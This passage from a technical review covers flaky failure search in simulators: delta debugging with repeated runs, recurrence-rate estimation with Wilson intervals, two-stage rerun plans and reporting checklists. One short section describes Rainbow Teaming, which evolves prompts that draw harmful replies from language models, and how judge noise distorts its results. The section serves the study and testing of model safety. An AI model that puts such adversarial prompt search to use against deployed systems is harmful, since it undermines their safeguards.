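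SimFusion trains a classifier to predict when a fast simulator and a detailed one will produce the same verdict. It runs those scenarios in the fast simulator and the rest in the detailed one. On average, it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator. A failure counted as confirmed if it appeared in the detailed simulator, which the researchers treated as the reference.

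The two-simulator setup used by Sorokin and colleagues provides little evidence about whether failures recur. They reran SimFusion scenarios in the detailed simulator when they saw inconsistent outcomes, and report that preliminary experiments showed no substantial flakiness, but they do not give a rate. A single run can't show inconsistency, so this rule catches noise only in scenarios that already have a second result. The published agreement rates compare one verdict from each simulator, so some of the disagreement could be ordinary variation between runs.

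### Prompts that make a language model fail

Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), presents Rainbow Teaming after MADRID and applies the same kind of search to language models. Rainbow Teaming evolves a varied collection of prompts intended to draw undesirable replies from a model.

Noise can enter such an archive in two places. A language model usually samples its reply, so the same prompt may produce a harmful answer once and a refusal the next time. If another model judges the replies, its judgments can also be wrong or change between runs. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful reply 10% of the time, and the judge flags every harmful reply along with 5% of the harmless ones. The judge then flags 14.5% of all replies, and about 69% of the flagged replies are harmful. If the prompt leads to a harmful reply only 1% of the time, this share falls to about 17%.

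A tester can check the two sources of noise separately, by judging the stored reply again to see whether the judge is consistent, and by sampling new replies to the same prompt to see how often the failure recurs. If the judge always misreads the same kind of reply, repetition will not reveal the mistake, so a person or a different judge has to read the reply.

### Practice by study

The searches differ most in what they did after finding a failure. Of the searches here, only MultiSim reran every selected failure a fixed number of times. The table covers the individual searches but not Nikolaidis's general framework or the language-model example.

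| Search | Source of the descriptor | Runs per scenario during the search | Check after the search | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADRID, Samvelyan and colleagues | Inputs: ball position and reference policy | Four repetitions of two matches | Not stated | Regret and scoring rates from the search; recurrence on fresh runs not stated |
| Shared autonomy, Fontaine and Nikolaidis | Mostly inputs; one measure of the person's behavior during the run | One, with human errors fixed in advance | Replays of selected entries, some on a real robot | Causes of failures in deterministic scenarios |
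| Digital siblings, Biagiola and colleagues | Inputs: road characteristics | Search in one simulator, then a transfer to the other | Comparison with a digital twin | Better prediction of failures than with either simulator alone |
| MultiSim, Sorokin and colleagues | Inputs: curvature and number of turns, used after the search | One in each of two simulators | Five runs in a third simulator, for up to three failures per cell | Share of failures that recurred in all five runs |
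| SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues | No quality-diversity archive | One, in the simulator chosen by the classifier | Failures from the fast simulator checked in the detailed one; reruns after inconsistent outcomes | Number of confirmed failures; recurrence rates not stated |

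## Reproducing a found failure and reporting how often it recurs

An engineer who takes a failure from an archive first has to reproduce it. The recorded test often contains far more than is needed to trigger the failure, and if the test is also flaky, it is hard to tell which parts matter. Valle and colleagues tried a method for shortening failing tests whose results change from run to run. The shortened tests failed more often than the originals, so shortening might reduce flakiness as well as save an engineer's time.

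### Ordinary delta debugging

Their method extends delta debugging, a procedure that removes parts of a failing input and checks whether the program still fails. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this work, which programmers had usually done by hand. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the failing input into two parts and test each part alone. If one still fails, discard the other and start again with the failing part.
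2. If neither fails alone, split the input into more and smaller parts. Test each part, then test the whole input with each part removed in turn.
3. Whenever a smaller version fails, continue from that version.
4. Stop when the parts are single elements and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

The result is 1-minimal, so removing any single element makes the failure disappear. Removing two elements at once might still leave a smaller input that fails, but checking every combination would take too many tests. In an example from Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions. The algorithm reduced these to three and cut an 896-line web page to the one line that caused the crash, using 139 test runs.

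The algorithm runs each candidate once and treats the result as final, which causes two kinds of error when runs are random. Suppose every correctly shortened version of a test fails in 30% of runs. Each one then has a 70% chance of passing its single run, which would make the algorithm keep a part it should have removed. It would make five correct reductions in a row only 0.2% of the time. The opposite error happens when the algorithm tries many candidates that rarely fail. If 50 candidates each fail in 2% of runs, the chance that at least one fails when tried is 64%, and the algorithm would then continue from a test that is nearly useless for debugging.

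Others worked on this problem before Valle and colleagues. In *Minimizing GUI Event Traces*, Clapp, Bastani and colleagues adapted delta debugging to Android apps that respond differently to the same taps, looking for short sequences that reach a chosen screen with high probability. *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022), which concerns software for designing circuits, suggests using random inputs to search for a new small test if a large one is too erratic to shorten.

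### Delta debugging with repeated runs

The basic version of the method by Valle and colleagues replaces the single run with a statistical comparison:

1. Run the original test repeatedly and group its failures into clusters of similar ones. Select the largest cluster.
2. Cut off everything after the failure, then remove the first half of what remains.
3. Run the shortened test 30 times and count the runs that end in a failure from the selected cluster.
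4. Compare the failure rates of the two tests with Fisher's exact test, and the characteristics of their failures with the Mann-Whitney test.
5. If the shortened test passes both comparisons, remove another piece half as large as the last. Otherwise, put back a piece of that size. Stop when the pieces are smaller than one element.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference in observed failure rates at least as large as the one found if two test cases have the same true failure rate. The Mann-Whitney test takes a measurement from each failing run, such as where a robot left its track, ranks the values from both test cases together, and checks whether those from one test case tend to rank higher.

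The clusters prevent the algorithm from replacing one failure with another, but they depend on the clustering method. For the rover, K-means, a common method, split one group of failures into three even though the group's standard deviation was only 5 centimetres. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping bell curves, found one group.

Valle and colleagues choose the largest cluster because they assume that the most frequent failure is the most critical. This can be the wrong choice in failure search. If a scenario ends in a slow scrape in 20% of runs and a hard impact in 10%, the algorithm would keep the scrape. A tester who cares more about the impact should select the impact cluster instead.

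The procedure is also less thorough than ordinary delta debugging. It only moves the starting point, so irrelevant events between the new start and the failure stay in the test. It needs few steps, though. A test with 6,558 elevator passengers takes about 13 halvings, or 390 runs at 30 runs per step.

The optimized version of the algorithm saves runs by testing each shortened input only once at first. If that run ends in a failure from the selected cluster, and the failure lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, the algorithm provisionally accepts the shortened input. Otherwise, it runs the input the full 30 times, and if those results don't match either, it returns to an earlier version of the input. A final check with 30 runs catches reductions accepted because of a single chance failure.

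A third version looks for moments when the system is at rest, such as when all elevators have stopped with their doors open. It starts the shortened test from the last such moment before the failure and tries earlier ones if the failure does not recur. This avoids starting mid-movement, but it works only if the simulator can start from a chosen state.

### Results for elevators and a rover

The elevator experiment used six recordings of a full day's traffic in two buildings, with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers each. In the rover experiment, a simulated robot followed three tracks modeled on Formula One circuits, and leaving the track counted as a failure. Valle and colleagues ran each version of the algorithm ten times per test. They compared how long the versions took, how much they shortened the test and how often the shortened test reproduced the failure.

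| Optimized version compared with basic version | Elevator, six tests | Rover, three tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Lower median in all six, significant in two | Lower median in all three, significant in one |
| Amount removed | More in all six, significant in three | More in all three, significant in two |
| Reproduction rate | Higher in three and equal in three, significant in one | Slightly higher in two and similar in one, none significant |

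Both versions reached a 100% reproduction rate on three of the elevator tests. For the rover, the optimized version's median reproduction rate was 100% on two tracks and above 80% on the third. The time savings were clearest for failures late in a long test, where there is more to remove.

The evidence for starting from moments of rest is weaker. Across the nine tests and three measures, only three of 27 comparisons with the optimized version have a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce one or two. In one of those three, the third version did worse, taking an average of 43 minutes longer on one elevator test. The paper's text also reports a significantly higher reproduction rate on the sixth elevator test, but its table gives a p-value of 0.052 for that test and shows the significant improvement on the third test instead.

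### Whether shorter tests fail more often

Valle and colleagues report that the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals in every case. If the reproduction rate of each of nine independent tests were equally likely to rise or fall, all nine would move in the same direction only 0.4% of the time. They suggest that each additional step gives a run another chance to diverge. For example, if each step has a 1% chance of making the run diverge, 37% of runs complete 100 steps without diverging and 90% complete ten.

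The algorithm also favors this result because it rejects a shorter test that fails much less often than the original but accepts one that fails more often. This selection would inflate the reported rate if the rate came from the same runs used to accept the test, and the paper does not describe separate runs for the final rate. The paper also does not test whether the increase over the original tests is significant, since its p-values compare versions of the algorithm with one another.

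Some of the increase may come from the new starting state, because the shortened rover tests begin at a position and heading recorded on the way to the failure. Suppose the rover drifts left before a bend in 30% of runs, and leaves the track in 90% of those runs but only 5% of the others. The full test fails about 31% of the time, while a test that starts after the drift fails 90% of the time. The shorter test is better for debugging the bend, but its failure rate does not apply to the original test because it leaves out how often the rover drifts.

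Shortening can also make a failure less reliable. Hypothesis' *The Threshold Problem* describes how this happened in Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tool can treat any example that runs longer than a deadline as a failure and then look for a smaller example that also fails. Because smaller examples are usually faster, this search tends to end with one that barely exceeds the deadline and may finish in time on the next run.

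The same problem arises in the pedestrian scenario, where the near-miss rate rose from 15% to 91% as the step-out time increased from 2.20 to 2.32 seconds. A tester who looks for the earliest step-out time that still produces a near miss might stop at 2.25 seconds, where the rate is only about 50%. Removing unrelated events can make a failure more reproducible, but reducing a quantity that causes the failure often makes it less reproducible. A tester who reduces such a quantity should check the failure rate at each step, as Valle and colleagues do.

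### Similar results do not prove equal rates

A significance test can easily miss a large drop in the failure rate when each input has only 30 runs. If the original fails in 15 of 30 runs (50%) and the shortened version in 7 of 30 (23%), Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

Valle and colleagues use a stricter rule based on the odds ratio, which divides the odds of failure in one test by the odds in the other. They accept a shorter test if the ratio is below 1.68, or if the shorter test fails significantly more often. If the original fails in 15 of 30 runs, the shorter test must fail in at least 12 of 30. A shorter test with a true failure rate of 30% has a 16% chance of reaching 12, while one that fails as often as the original has a 10% chance of falling short.

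The Mann-Whitney test is even weaker when few runs fail. With three failing runs of each test, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, so the result would not be significant even if the two kinds of failure were completely different.

Valle and colleagues warn that finding no significant difference between their algorithms does not prove that the algorithms perform equally well. The same is true of the inputs they compare. A confidence interval for the difference shows how much remains uncertain. If two inputs each fail in 15 of 30 runs, their true failure rates could still differ by about 24 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to five points would take about 770 runs of each input.

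An engineer rarely needs such precision, because a shortened test only has to fail often and in the same way as the original. The engineer only needs to show that its failure rate is above a useful minimum, such as 50%.

### Estimating the recurrence rate

The run that discovered a failure should not count towards its recurrence rate. The scenario is in the archive because that run failed, so including it always adds a failure. If a scenario fails 5% of the time, the estimate from four reruns averages 5%, but including the discovery run raises that average to 24%.

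Even an unbiased estimate can be very imprecise. For k failures in n reruns, let p = k/n and z = 1.96. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

A method for calculating 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated uses. The simpler formula p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n) is unreliable when reruns or failures are few. For three failures in four reruns, it gives an interval of 33% to 117%, and for no failures in 30 reruns, it gives an interval of zero width.

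| Failures in fresh reruns | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 0–49% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 30–95% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 51–100% |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 5–36% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9–23% |
| 45 of 300 | 15% | 11–19% |

A failure that recurs in three of four reruns is not extremely rare, but it could happen in a third of runs or in nearly all of them. More runs narrow this range slowly. Estimating a 5% failure rate to within about two percentage points takes roughly 460 runs.

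If a failure does not recur, the tester can report an upper limit on its rate. With no failures in n runs, the one-sided 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 9.5% for 30 runs. The two-sided 95% Wilson interval for the same result has an upper limit of 11%, so a report should name the method. Thirty passes therefore do not rule out a failure that happens in one run out of 20. A tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

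The tester should choose the number of reruns in advance. Rerunning a scenario until the failure returns, then dividing one by the number of runs, overestimates the failure rate on average. For a true rate of 5%, this estimate averages about 16%. When the failure returns within a few runs, the estimate is very high, and the low estimates from longer sequences do not fully offset this.

The intervals also assume independent runs, but runs on a shared computer may not be independent. If 30 runs come in three batches of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between runs in the same batch, they give about as much information as 16 independent runs. Restarting the simulator for each run and mixing the order of the scenarios reduces this problem.

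### Two stages for 1,000 entries

Running every entry in an archive of 1,000 scenarios 30 times would take 30,000 runs. A tester can avoid most of these runs by first running every entry a few times and then repeating only a selection of them.

Suppose 700 of the scenarios fail 5% of the time, 200 fail 30% of the time and 100 fail 90% of the time. The tester does not know which are which. Four reruns of each, 4,000 in total, would on average sort them as follows.

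| Recurrences in four reruns | Fail 5% of the time | Fail 30% of the time | Fail 90% of the time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | 48 | 0 | 618 |
| One or two | 130 | 135 | 5 | 270 |
| Three or four | 0 | 17 | 95 | 112 |

The archive's average recurrence rate is 18.5%, and an estimate from these 4,000 runs would usually be within one percentage point of it, but the rates of individual entries remain very uncertain.

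In the second stage, the tester runs the 112 scenarios in the bottom row another 30 times each, which takes 3,360 runs. To avoid ignoring failures that are rare but severe, the tester also picks the 40 most severe entries that did not recur and runs each 59 times, for another 2,360 runs. If each of the 40 fails in 5% of runs, about 38 will fail at least once. Both stages together take 9,720 runs, about a third as many as 30 runs for every entry.

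The first-stage reruns were meant to correct the optimizer's curse, but choosing entries by their rerun results introduces it again, so those results overestimate how often the selected entries fail on average. The 112 selected scenarios failed in an average of 90% of their first-stage reruns, but their true average failure rate is 81%. For the 17 scenarios with a true failure rate of 30%, the first-stage average was 77%.

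The tester should therefore use only the second-stage runs to calculate the failure rates of selected entries. Adding the first-stage runs would raise the average estimate for those 17 scenarios from 30% to about 36%. In the 30 new runs, one of these scenarios typically fails 9 times, which gives an interval of 17% to 48%. A scenario that fails 90% of the time typically fails 27 times, which gives an interval of 74% to 97%, so the second stage separates the two groups well.

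Selecting again from the second-stage results creates the same problem. Of the 95 scenarios with a true failure rate of 90%, about four will fail in all 30 runs by chance. A tester who features these four and reports that they always fail overstates their failure rate. Running the featured scenarios again with new seeds gives a fair estimate. The tester can also report all 112 scenarios with their intervals, as long as readers know that about six of the intervals will miss the true rate.

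### What a replay with the original seed proves

If a scenario fails again when replayed with its recorded seed, this proves that the failure can happen with that simulator and software, but it does not show how often. If the simulator has no unintended randomness, 100 replays with the same seed give no more information about the recurrence rate than one replay.

Comparing these replays with runs on fresh seeds can still help explain the failure.

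| Failures in ten runs with the original seed | Failures in 20 runs with fresh seeds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | The scenario fails almost regardless of the random numbers |
| 10 | 1 | The failure depends on unusual random numbers, which the seed reproduces |
| 5 | 10 | Something that the seed does not control decides the result |
| 0 | 0 | The failure is rare and outside the seed's control, or the tester did not record an important setting |

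*An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* adds a cause that a seed does not control: programs that read memory they have not set or should not access.

Rerunning the original seed is also a poor test of a repair. Suppose an engineer changes the braking software, and the car now slows down earlier. Other vehicles may then respond differently, causing the simulator to draw a different number of random values. After that point, the same seed no longer produces the same events, so the pedestrian might not hesitate. The failure can disappear even though the car would still hit a pedestrian who hesitated.

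Checking a repair therefore also takes fresh seeds. If the true failure rate was 15%, 19 passes in a row would be evidence at the 95% level that the rate has fallen. But if the 15% was estimated from 3 failures in 20 runs, the true rate could be as low as about 5%, and requiring 59 passes in a row would be safer.

### What a failure report should state

Flageat and Cully propose methods for comparing quality-diversity algorithms, and Osikowicz and colleagues advise researchers on preparing driving experiments. Neither set of advice was written for reports of individual failures, so this published guidance covers only part of what readers need. The table below shows which items are adapted from it and which follow from the evidence on noisy tests.

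| Item | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware | Versions of the simulator, agent and test code; time step and other settings; computer and load | Evidence: flakiness varied with the setup and processor load |
| Determinism check | How often ordinary scenarios changed their results before the search | Guidance: Osikowicz and colleagues |
| Seeds | The discovery seed, the rerun seeds and any randomness they do not control | Evidence: seeded simulations still changed their results |
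| Rerun counts | Fresh runs per entry, and how the tester chose entries for more runs | Evidence: Amini and colleagues found that reruns changed the number of failing tests |
| Recurrence rate | Failures and fresh runs, with an interval and its method | Evidence: archived failures are a biased selection, and small samples are imprecise |
| Share in the recorded cell | Separate figures for all reruns and for failing reruns | Evidence: a failure can recur in a different cell |
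| Claimed and corrected coverage | Cells filled before and after the reruns, with the number of runs behind the correction | Guidance: Flageat and Cully |
| Later changes | Any shortened or altered test, with its own counts | Evidence: a changed test can have a different failure rate |

A report should also give separate totals for search runs and measurement runs, because a tester planning a similar search needs to know how many of each to expect.

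The report for the pedestrian scenario would give the near miss's recurrence rate as 3 in 20 runs with fresh seeds, or 15%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 5% to 36%. If all three near misses fell in the recorded cell, then 15% of all reruns and 100% of failing reruns landed there. The 100% figure supports the description of the failure, but only weakly, because it rests on three runs. Another scenario might fail reliably, in 18 of 20 reruns, but land in its recorded cell in only six, which would make its recorded speed or distance unreliable.

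Corrected coverage is harder to report after a two-stage plan, because most entries have only four reruns. If the noise is half a cell wide on each of two axes, the average of four runs still puts about 36% of entries in the wrong cell. A tester who can't run the whole archive more times can rerun a random sample of entries many times and report how many still belong in their recorded cells. The sample does not directly give the corrected coverage, because the tester can tell that two entries belong in the same cell only after rerunning both.
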